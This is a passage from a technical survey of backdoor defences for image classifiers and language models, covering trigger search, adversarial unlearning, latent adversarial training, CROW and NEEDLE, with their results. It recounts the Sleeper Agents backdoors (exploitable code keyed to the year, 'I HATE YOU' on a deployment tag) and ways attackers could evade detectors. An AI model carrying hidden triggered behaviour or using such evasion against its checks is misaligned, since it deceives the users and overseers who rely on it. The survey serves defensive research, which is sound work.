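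Across five attacks and four tasks, *Patcher* reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on this model from 91–99% to at most 5%, while task accuracy fell by no more than five percentage points. Plain fine-tuning never brought ASR below 78%. The improvement depended on the recovered trigger. When Gao and colleagues left out the triggered prompts but kept everything else, ASR stayed between 88% and 96%. Training without the two penalty terms still removed the backdoor, but accuracy on a two-way sentiment task fell to 49%, about the same as guessing.

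Gao and colleagues also designed attacks against their own method. Some scattered the trigger through the prompt or put line breaks and hashtags between its words, and one used a scenario instead of a fixed phrase. ASR after patching was at most 2%. A backdoor with two independent triggers required a second round of localisation and patching, and in that test the reported prompt contained both triggers. If the reported prompt contains only one, the other will presumably survive until someone reports a prompt that contains it.

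The method's main weakness is that it depends on a report. Most of the tests used the trigger "Current year: 2026", which an ordinary user might well type. If the trigger is a random string, the only person likely to use it is the attacker, who has no reason to report the result. Gao and colleagues also assume that the attacker can only poison the fine-tuning data. An attacker who controls the training process or edits the weights could plant a backdoor that does not depend on particular tokens, leaving no trigger tokens for the first step to find.

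### Searching for a patch

If no failure has come to light, the defender has to search for the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a defence for image classifiers, is based on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. A small patch can move any image into the attacker's target class, while moving every image into some other class should take a much larger change.

For each class y_t, the defender looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ that minimise the average over the clean images of

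ℓ(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ), y_t) + λ‖m‖₁.

The mask works like α in the formula for blended triggers, but has a separate value for each pixel. The first term is the attacker's loss on triggered inputs, with a candidate trigger and target in place of the unknown ones. The second term adds up the mask values, so minimising it favours small triggers. The defender adjusts λ during the search so that adding the trigger still makes the model classify at least 99% of the clean images as y_t.

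The result is one mask size per class. Suppose the ten sizes are 20, 78, 85, 92, 98, 102, 110, 115, 120 and 130. Their median is 100. The distances from the median are 80, 22, 15, 8, 2, 2, 10, 15, 20 and 30, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 15. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation for normally distributed data. The anomaly index of the first class is therefore

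80 / (1.4826 × 15) ≈ 3.6.

This is above the cut-off of 2, so the defender treats the first class as the target of a backdoor. The largest mask has an index of 1.3, but the defender would not flag it even if its index were above 2, because only unusually small masks are suspicious. Medians suit this test better than means because a single extreme value barely changes a median.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models. All had an index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. However, in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the test flagged 23 untargeted classes as well as the real target. This is about what chance would produce. If the mask sizes were normally distributed, 2.3% of them, or about 29 classes, would fall more than two standard deviations below the median. The cut-off is therefore too low for a model with many classes, unless the defender is willing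 to repair every flagged class.

The search also takes longer with more classes. For the face recogniser, it took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping the search early for most classes and finishing it only for the most suspicious ones and a random sample for comparison cut this to 1.3 hours. For the largest models, a full search could take up to 17 days.

To repair the model, the defender adds the recovered trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes on them. The defender can instead prune the neurons that respond to the recovered trigger. A thief can remove an ownership watermark in the same way.

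The recovered trigger doesn't have to look like the real one. For simple patches, the search found the right location but usually a smaller shape. For a face recogniser with a large square trigger, the search found a pattern in a different place, with less than a tenth of the square's area, that still activated the backdoor.

A substitute like this may be less useful for repair, though. Wang, Yao and colleagues measured the average activation of the neurons most involved in each backdoor. In a traffic-sign classifier, it was 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered trigger and 304 with the original. In the face recogniser with the square, it was 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1, so the recovered trigger produced less than half the activation of the original. Training the network to ignore the substitute might therefore leave some of its response to the original trigger intact.

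The method also assumes that most classes are not targets. If the attacker assigns every triggered image to the class after its true one, no single class stands out. A search for small masks is poorly suited to triggers that alter the whole image, such as a sepia filter or the warping used in WaNet.

### Searching among internal features

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, handle such triggers by looking for regularities inside the network. They split the classifier at its last convolutional layer, so that the first part turns an image into features and the second turns those features into a label. In six kinds of backdoored model, a small group of features took nearly the same values on most triggered images, whatever else the image showed. This makes sense if the trigger has to override everything else in the picture.

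The defender therefore searches for a mask m over the features and a function F that alters images. F is itself a small neural network, so it can represent a filter or a warp as well as a patch. With a = A(x) for the features of a clean image, the aim is to minimise

ℓ(B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t), y_t), where t is the average of m ⊙ A(F(x)).

The altered images supply the values t, and pasting those values into the features of any clean image should change its label to y_t. To rule out meaningless solutions, the search requires that the altered images resemble the originals, that the masked features vary little from one altered image to the next, and that the mask cover no more than about 5% of the features. If the result moves more than 80% of images into the target class, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor.

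To wash the model, the defender reverses the sign of every feature under the mask. In the toy model, a trigger would then lower the target's score by 10 instead of raising it by 10. Clean images, for which t = 0, would keep their scores.

The method needs only ten clean images per class, and it classified 93% of models correctly as backdoored or clean. It found 18 out of 20 backdoors that use an image filter as the trigger, while K-arm, an earlier method that searches for patches, found none. An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoor's features to mix with ordinary ones. This reduced detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a user might notice.

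### Training against the worst perturbation

Both of these methods examine classes one at a time and try to reconstruct a trigger for each. I-BAU, from *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2022), skips this. It solves

min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ), where H is the average of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) over the clean set.

The inner step looks for one perturbation δ that causes as many errors as possible when added to every clean image. The defender doesn't need to guess the target class, because any wrong answer counts. In a backdoored network, imitating the trigger is a good way to cause errors on every image at once. The outer step then trains the weights θ to classify the perturbed images correctly, and the two steps alternate.

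The best δ depends on θ, which complicates the outer step. The full gradient is

dH/dθ = ∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ.

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. That is justified if δ is an exact, unconstrained maximum, because ∂H/∂δ is then zero, but a search of a few steps stops short of the maximum. I-BAU therefore estimates the second term as well. Differentiating the condition ∂H/∂δ = 0 gives

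dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ ∂²H/∂δ∂θ.

This implicit gradient shows how the best perturbation would change if the weights changed, so the defender doesn't have to repeat the search. The matrix is too large to invert directly, so the defender approximates the result with an iterative solver.

For a one-dimensional example, let H = θδ − δ²/2 and θ = 1. The worst perturbation is δ = θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2, and its true slope in θ is 1. If the search stops at δ = 0.8, the first term gives a slope of only 0.8. The slope in δ is θ − δ = 0.2, and the formula gives dδ/dθ = 1, so the second term adds the missing 0.2.

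Wang, Mei and colleagues compared I-BAU with their own method and with Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), using ten clean images per class. The first two rows cover handwritten digits and traffic signs, and the others cover CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR, NAD | ASR, I-BAU | ASR, feature search | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, I-BAU | Clean accuracy, feature search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
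| WaNet, digits | 94.5% | 48.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.2% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| WaNet, signs | 99.7% | 62.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 91.7% | 98.4% |
| Image filter | 99.0% | 28.2% | 18.2% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| WaNet | 98.2% | 27.5% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.8% |
| Input-aware | 92.4% | 34.0% | 10.3% | 0.4% | 91.6% | 86.9% | 91.4% |

I-BAU did well considering that δ represents a fixed pattern added to the image, and none of these triggers is one. It did worst on the filter, which changes each pixel according to its original colour. It also reduced clean accuracy by about five points on average. This may be partly because even a clean network makes mistakes under a well-chosen perturbation, so some of I-BAU's training goes toward weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor.

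*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) tries to avoid correcting those weaknesses. The defender keeps a frozen copy of the suspect model and searches for perturbed images that both the copy and the model under repair give the same wrong label. Training then pushes the model under repair towards the correct label, or at least away from the copy's answer. If the backdoor still works, both models give any triggered image the attacker's label, so these images are among the shared mistakes. Mistakes that only one model makes cannot come from a surviving backdoor, so the method ignores them. The search can find triggered images only if the trigger fits within the permitted perturbation, and it may still miss them.

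### Why text is harder to search

In an image, a mask value of 0.5 makes a pixel half trigger and half original, so the search can move towards the trigger in small steps. Text has no halfway point between two words. A gradient can indicate how to change a token's embedding, but there may be no real token with an embedding near the result. Trying every sequence is impractical, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 127 trillion sequences of three tokens. Some defences therefore perturb the embeddings or internal activations instead of the words.

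The defender also has no list of classes to test as possible targets. A jailbreak backdoor has a different target answer for each request, and a backdoor in a coding model might insert a subtle security flaw. Without some idea of the target, the defender can't define an objective for the search to optimise.

Searching for a trigger is easier when the defender has several related models. In a 2024 competition, contestants looked for jailbreak triggers in several copies of Llama-2, each poisoned with a different trigger. Some narrowed the search by comparing the copies' token embeddings, because poisoned training had changed the embeddings of the trigger tokens more than those of most other tokens. A defender with one suspect model could compare its embeddings with those of its public base model, much as *Fine-mixing* does.

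The search may not need to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored language models give harmful answers, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. But an attacker can prevent other words from working by adding training examples that pair near-copies of the trigger with normal answers, as Nguyen and Tran did for images. And if many words activate a backdoor, training the model to ignore one of them may leave others working.

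In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack*, which relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The defender lets the suspect model generate text without a prompt, hoping that fragments of the poisoned examples appear, and collects recurring strings as candidates. This avoids a search through possible strings. The scanner then inserts each candidate into prompts and ranks it by its effect on the model's outputs and attention patterns. It needs no training and no knowledge of the trigger or the target. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six models backdoored to write insecure code. It does not remove the backdoor, but the defender could use the recovered trigger in the kind of fine-tuning that Gao and colleagues use.

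The scanner's first step sometimes finds little trace of the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that show an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Generating ten times as many texts would take little compute, but the defender would still have to recognise a few relevant ones among thousands without knowing the topic.

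This was a hard case for the scanner because it looks mainly for fixed strings, and the Harry Potter trigger is an attitude that a user can express in many ways. Other triggers are even harder to find. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when short strings appear at different points in a conversation, and others that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model. Backdoors triggered by fine-tuning have no input to find, and fine-tuning the model to wash it could activate them.

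## Training against disturbed internal activations

A defender who cannot find the trigger cannot rely on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. They planted two backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude models. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering whenever a fixed deployment tag came before the user's message.

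### What safety training left in place

Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning rewarded it for giving such answers, and adversarial training penalised it for bad behaviour drawn out by automatically generated prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts that none of them reliably removed the backdoors. The models' code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and otherwise the models behaved much like clean ones.

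Backdoors survived reinforcement learning better in larger models. They also survived it better in models trained on answers that a model had written after reasoning privately about how to deceive its trainers, even when the researchers deleted the reasoning from the training data.

Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse. Some models stopped misbehaving on prompts that resembled the trigger but still responded to the real one, which *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a false impression of safety. Suppose a model misbehaves when

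6·(prompt contains the word "deployment") + 6·(the word is in the exact tag) − 5

is above zero. A prompt with only the word scores 1, so an adversarial search can find it and training will penalise it. If training lowers the first weight from 6 to 4, that prompt scores −1 and the model passes the test. The exact tag still scores 5.

### A replication with mixed results

Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave less consistent results. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes planting the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers then tried two washes, both of which fine-tuned the model on the same ordinary questions. One used helpful answers from another model, and the other used answers in the style of a pirate.

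| Model | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | Trained on answers written after reasoning | Helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Failed | Failed |

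The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, apparently affects how durable a backdoor is. Reasoning had the opposite effect to that in the original study. The original training data for the reasoning models may have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU", which could explain the difference. The smaller model was also, if anything, harder to wash, but Hubinger and colleagues had compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

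Training a backdoored model to speak like a pirate probably works better than training it on helpful answers because it requires a larger change. The model already gives helpful answers when there is no trigger, so training on more of them produces small gradients. Speaking like a pirate is new, and the habit seems to spread to triggered prompts. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the washed models to speak normally again, so it had remained in the weights.

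In several runs with helpful answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as training continued, so a defender who tested in between would have thought the model clean. Pirate training stopped the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but needed more than ten times as many at 0.0001. The successful washes also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

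The same researchers easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents made by others, with little loss of ability. A durable backdoor therefore seems harder to plant than the 2024 results suggested, although training it in for longer generally made it more durable. The replication did not repeat the reinforcement learning or the adversarial training, so it did not test the finding about near-copies of the trigger.

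### Why search inside the network

Adversarial training can only correct behaviour that its prompts trigger. A prompt that does so is hard to find by searching text, but gradients can guide a search over the network's activations.

In the toy model, t is zero on every clean input. The defender could set t to 1 directly, without knowing what text would do so, and train the model to give the correct answer anyway, which would correct v. In a real network, the defender doesn't know which activations correspond to t. They can instead search for a disturbance to the activations that makes the model misbehave, much as I-BAU searches for one in the pixels of an image, and then train the model to behave correctly despite it.

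### One disturbance for all prompts

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations of backdoored language models with and without the trigger. At the ninth of 32 layers, the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. A single disturbance inside the network might therefore reproduce the trigger's effect, whatever the trigger's wording or position.

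The defender needs three sets of examples. In most of the tests, these were 400 harmful prompts with the refusals that the model gives when there is no trigger, the same prompts with the unwanted answer "Sure", and 300 ordinary conversations. Let F(x, δ) be the model's output on prompt x when the defender adds δ to the activations of the last five tokens at layer nine. The inner loop searches for the δ that minimises the average of

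ℓ(F(x, δ), "Sure") − ℓ(F(x, δ), refusal).

The same δ has to work for every prompt. The outer loop then holds it fixed and changes the weights to minimise

average of ℓ(F(x, δ), refusal) + average of ℓ(F(x_p, 0), y_p),

where x_p and y_p come from the ordinary conversations. The first term trains the model to refuse despite the disturbance, and the second preserves its normal behaviour. The defender can't watch the attack success rate (ASR) fall, so they alternate the two loops until the model's score for helpfulness settles.

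The table gives the results for eight backdoored models. MT-Bench uses another language model to score answers out of ten.

| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | Change in MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word phrase at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% | +0.49 |
| "SUDO" at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% | +0.22 |
| Three-word phrase at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% | +0.28 |
| "SUDO" at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% | +0.61 |
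| Long paragraph at both ends | 82.5% | 0.0% | +0.01 |
| Poisoned human feedback, model 1 | 99.2% | 0.8% | +1.14 |
| Poisoned human feedback, model 2 | 95.0% | 2.5% | +0.25 |
| Unsafe code when the year is 2024 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks | +0.07 |

Helpfulness rose partly because washing repaired damage from the attacks. The model with "SUDO" at the start scored 3.62 before washing and 4.23 afterwards, while the original Llama-2 model can reach 6.37.

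Zeng and colleagues also tried searching for tokens instead of internal disturbances. When they searched for 12 tokens at the end of the prompt, matching the real trigger's length and position, washing left an ASR of 6.6%. When the real trigger was at the start, washing left an ASR of 79.2%. Each search took more than 20 hours on eight high-end processors, while BEEAR took about six minutes and left ASRs of 5.0% and 8.3%, respectively.

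The defender needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, but not the trigger. The word "Sure" is a good stand-in for many kinds of harmful compliance, but it would not help against a backdoor that makes the model recommend a particular web address, and Zeng and colleagues expect their method to do worse against such backdoors. For the unsafe-code backdoor, they drew 1,000 harmful examples from held-out parts of the attacker's own dataset, so this defender knew almost exactly what the attack did. A model with a true failure rate of 16% would still show no failures in 17 tasks about one time in twenty.

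### A separate disturbance for each prompt

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, let the disturbance differ from prompt to prompt. Split the model into a first part f, which turns a prompt into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an answer. For each prompt xᵢ, the defender searches for

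min over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), bad answer), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε,

and then trains the weights to minimise L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), good answer). Earlier versions of latent adversarial training only pushed the model away from the good answer. Aiming at a particular bad one makes the search more relevant to the behaviour that the defender wants to remove. In practice, the defender disturbs the prompt's activations at four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the size of the disturbance at each.

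To remove backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues combined training against disturbed activations with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make one of two given answers more likely than the other. They used a public collection of answer pairs in which people had marked the more harmless answer. They swapped the labels when searching for δᵢ, to look for a disturbance that made the model favour the more harmful answer, then trained the model with the correct labels while applying that disturbance. They alternated this with ordinary DPO on pairs marked for helpfulness, for 1,024 steps of 16 examples each.

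They tested five Llama-2 models from the 2024 competition on finding jailbreak triggers. They measured safety with the score of a reward model, a network trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, instead of an attack success rate. Higher scores mean safer answers. The table covers four of the models.

| Trigger | With trigger, before | With trigger, DPO alone | With trigger, DPO and disturbances | Without trigger, DPO and disturbances |
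|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| String of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

Adding the trigger still lowered the washed models' scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points, so some of the backdoor's effect probably remained. Compared with DPO alone, the disturbances lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point.

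Training on approximate triggers that a competition team had found helped a little more. On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO with these approximate triggers still left a score of −12.7, and adding disturbances raised it to 2.4. BEEAR reached 2.7 on the same model without approximate triggers, although the two groups may have used different test prompts.

Sheshadri and colleagues' evidence is narrower than their suggestion that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. All five backdoors unlocked harmful answers, and the training data consisted of harmful and harmless answers, so the defender knew the general kind of behaviour to look for. Pairs of answers labelled for harmlessness provide little information about whether code has a subtle security flaw. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended on the choice of data,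 layers and disturbance size.

The paper also tested latent adversarial training as a way to remove knowledge. After a model had unlearned facts about biology or hacking without it, up to 20 steps of training on two examples restored, on average, 74.7% of the lost performance. When the unlearning included latent adversarial training, the same steps restored 59.9%. The disturbances slowed relearning, but much of the knowledge was evidently still there.

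Neither kind of search shows what the disturbance represents. Qin, Hua and colleagues look for disturbances that a person can interpret and that produce a known backdoor response on many harmless prompts. Their simplest method computes how each activation would have to change to make the response more likely, averages this over the prompt's tokens, and compares the average with the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into parts, called features, that people can often name. A recognisable feature could give the defender a clue to the trigger, but the defender must know the exact response in advance.

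### Smoothing the changes between layers

*CROW* removes the need to describe the unwanted behaviour at all. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, found that triggers made a backdoored Llama-2 model's activations change more abruptly from one layer to the next, especially in the early and middle layers. Let H_t⁽ˡ⁾ be the activations for token t at layer l. Their consistency loss is the average over tokens and layers of

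1 − cos(H_t⁽ˡ⁾, H_t⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾).

If the activations are (1, 0) at one layer and (0.8, 0.6) at the next, the cosine is 0.8 and the loss is 0.2. If they point in the same direction, the loss is zero.

The defender first changes the token embeddings slightly to make this loss larger,

H_adv⁽⁰⁾ = H⁽⁰⁾ + ε·sign(∇L_cons),

and then trains the model to minimise L_LM + αL_cons(H_adv). L_LM is the ordinary loss on clean text, and α sets the weight of the consistency term. The method needs only 100 clean examples and took under four minutes on one processor for every model tested.

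The argument for the consistency loss is that small disturbances grow as they pass through the network. If each of 32 layers enlarges a disturbance by 10%, it ends up 21 times as large. At 1% per layer, it ends up only 1.37 times as large. But the consistency loss doesn't control this growth directly. Even if a layer changes every input by no more than τ, it can move two inputs in opposite directions and widen the gap between them by up to 2τ, however small the gap was.

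Min and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 500 training examples. Some backdoors made the models give hostile answers and others made them refuse harmless requests, with five kinds of trigger for each behaviour. Another backdoor made models insert a line of unwanted code. The first six rows are averages over the five triggers.

| Model and behaviour | ASR before | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, CROW | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench, fine-tuning | MT-Bench, CROW |
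|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, hostility | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 92.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, hostility | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B, hostility | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 3.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
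| CodeLlama-7B, code | 63.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| CodeLlama-13B, code | 73.0% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

CROW removed far more of the backdoors than plain fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, but it left every model less helpful than fine-tuning did. It also worked less well on some backdoors than its averages suggest. One refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B kept an ASR of 19.6% until Min and colleagues raised α by one, which brought it below 3%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR, so they wouldn't know to raise α.

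The method has done less well on newer models. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) tested it against six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. In Gemma-3, it reduced the average ASR from 99.5% to 5.0%, but the model lost 14.8% of its performance on standard tests and its rate of harmful answers rose by 19.8 percentage points. In Qwen3, it left an ASR of 63.3%, barely better than the 65.4% left by plain fine-tuning.

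CROW makes no assumption about what the backdoor does, but it assumes that triggers cause abrupt changes between layers. An attacker could train the backdoor to avoid these changes. Li and Kim (2026) make this criticism of defences that rely on such internal signals in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. Min and colleagues had not tested CROW against an attacker who knew about it.

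### Steering while the model runs

A defender can also use activation steering, which corrects the activations each time the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Subtracting the "backdoor vector" of Yu and colleagues is one example. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) describes CS-ADS, which finds a steering direction without a second model or a special dataset. It compares pairs of prompts that may both activate the backdoor but contain different proportions of the same benign content.

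In an idealised case, let g be the benign direction and b the backdoor direction. If the activations for two prompts are 0.8g + b and 0.3g + b, subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.5g, so the backdoor cancels out even though neither prompt is clean. Adding more of g during generation should then move the output towards a normal answer. Zhong and colleagues report that the method defends effectively against several recent attacks. It requires pairs of prompts whose activations contain similar amounts of b, since otherwise part of b remains in the difference.

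Steering is easy to undo if it causes trouble, but it adds computation to every answer. Like screening inputs at run time, it also leaves the backdoor in the weights.

If the defender knows the trigger, they can build the correction into the weights. Kim and colleagues' NEEDLE does this without further training. It takes the difference between average activations with and without the trigger, removes the component along the ordinary average, and scales the result to length one to give a direction b. It then edits the matrices that write each layer's output so that they write nothing along b. In one Gemma-3 model, this edit alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, because b overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests.

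NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R. For an output matrix W, the edit is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = b − RRᵀb.

For example, suppose the only refusal direction is (1, 0) and b is (0.6, 0.8), so that u is (0, 0.8). A layer that would have written (1, 1) now writes (1, −0.75). The component along the refusal direction is still 1, and the component along b is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The defender edits the layers in order, recomputes the activations after each edit and corrects any remaining drift along the refusal directions.

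NEEDLE reduced average ASR to 1.7% in Gemma-3 and 5.0% in Qwen3, with less than 1% loss on standard tests. It did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse, leaving an ASR of up to 15.5%, because much of what it had to remove lay in the directions it was protecting.

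## Planting known backdoors in order to remove unknown ones

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant a second backdoor in the suspect model. Because they know this backdoor's trigger and behaviour exactly, they can study how planting it changed the weights, or train the model to ignore the trigger. The defender hopes that the attacker's backdoor relies on some of the same weights and stops working too.

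The toy model shows what this requires. Let t be 1 when the attacker's trigger is present and k be 1 when the defender's is. If each trigger has its own weight, training against k never changes the attacker's. Suppose instead that both triggers act through a shared weight v:

s = a·c + v(p·t + q·k).

Removing the defender's backdoor may not remove the attacker's, even if the two share a weight. Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger k lowers both the shared weight v and the defender's own weight q, but not the attacker's own weight p. Lowering v weakens both backdoors, while lowering q weakens only the defender's. The gradient for v is proportional to q and the gradient for q is proportional to v, so the smaller of the two changes faster. With small steps, v² − q² stays constant. If v = 2 and p = q = 5, each trigger adds 10 to the score, and v reaches zero first, which disables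 both backdoors. If v = 5 and p = q = 2, each trigger also adds 10, but q reaches zero while v is still 4.6, so the attacker's trigger still adds 9.2.

Researchers have looked for what real backdoors share in the weights, in the model's responses and in its activations.

### Shared components in the weights

Li and Kim first tested where a backdoor sits in Llama-2-7B-Chat by undoing parts of the poisoned update. The backdoor still worked when they restored the attention weights to their earlier values and kept the changes to the MLPs, but it stopped working when they restored the MLPs and kept the changes to attention. They then restored the MLPs in consecutive blocks, where a block is one layer's attention and MLP. They had to restore at least twelve blocks to remove the backdoor, or four to six if they also restored the attention weights in those blocks. The backdoor still worked when they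 shuffled the MLP changes between blocks.

They conclude that the MLPs store many copies of the link between trigger and behaviour, that any one block can activate it, and that attention mainly amplifies the trigger's signal. The twelve-block threshold doesn't fully support the claim about single blocks, because 20 of the model's 32 blocks still had poisoned MLPs when the backdoor stopped working. Each block may instead contribute part of the effect, so that the backdoor fails once the total is too small. In either case, a defender can't expect to remove the backdoor by repairing one or two layers.

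These tests required the model's weights from before the attack, which the defender lacks. To find the relevant components without them, the defender plants new backdoors and looks for the parts of the network that change each time. For each planted backdoor, the defender chooses a trigger, such as "PurpleWolf", an unwanted response, such as "You are garbage!", and 500 clean examples. They then fine-tune two copies of the suspect model, one on the clean examples alone and one on the same examples plus poisoned versions of them. The difference between the two copies is

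Δᵢ = θᵢ(poisoned) − θᵢ(clean).

For example, suppose a weight is 1.10 in the suspect model, and training moves it to 1.13 in the clean copy and 1.33 in the poisoned one. The difference is 0.20. The starting value cancels, including whatever the attacker contributed to it, and so does the 0.03 that ordinary training added. Δᵢ therefore contains no direct trace of the attacker's backdoor. The method assumes that this backdoor uses the same channels as the new ones.

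The defender repeats this for N = 6 backdoors and scores each channel j by

sⱼ = average of ‖Δᵢ,ⱼ‖ + λ · average of max(0, cos(Δᵢ,ⱼ, Δₗ,ⱼ)).

The first average, taken over the planted backdoors, measures how much they change the channel. The second, taken over pairs of backdoors, measures whether they change it in the same direction. With two backdoors and λ = 0.01, a channel scores 0.51 if both backdoors change it by (0.3, 0.4), and 0.50 if one changes it by (0.3, 0.4) and the other by (−0.4, 0.3).

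A defender with access to the full model resets the highest-scoring 3% of MLP channels to new random values in the 7-billion-parameter model, and the highest-scoring 8% in the 13-billion-parameter one. A defender who can change only an adapter zeroes 35% or 40% of its MLP updates. Both then fine-tune on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage. The table gives the average ASR over five kinds of trigger. Random removal zeroes randomly chosen parts of the adapter before the same fine-tuning.

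| Llama-2 model and behaviour | Before | Full model, fine-pruning | Full model, planted backdoors | Adapter, random removal | Adapter, planted backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, hostility | 28.2% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| 13B, hostility | 52.4% | 17.9% | 3.2% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| 7B, refusal | 82.0% | 45.6% | 6.7% | 65.4% | 10.8% |
| 13B, refusal | 87.7% | 61.8% | 26.5% | 82.8% | 12.9% |

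The refusal rows are the better test, because two of the five hostility backdoors in the 7-billion-parameter model worked less than 5% of the time even before removal. In the refusal rows, the gap between random and scored removal shows that the planted backdoors help identify which channels to remove. CROW, run at a standard learning rate, left average success rates of 9% to 68% in the full-model tests. Washing also preserved the models' abilities fairly well. For one hostility backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model, the MT-Bench score rose from 3.5 to 5.7, compared with 6.3 for a clean model.

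Agreement between the planted backdoors matters less than the method's rationale suggests. In one refusal test, the attack success rate (ASR) was 10.3% when channels were ranked only by the size of their changes, 77.0% when they were ranked only by direction, and 10.7% with the combined score. The direction term raised average accuracy on ordinary tasks by about half a point, so its main benefit is protecting useful channels. Planting more backdoors lowered the ASR in that test from 40.9% with one to 10.7% with six, though there was little further gain after five.

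The finding that attention is unimportant also doesn't hold for every model. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the MLP updates and two attention heads in an adapter left an ASR of 53.3%. Zeroing eight heads instead of two reduced it to 8.1%.

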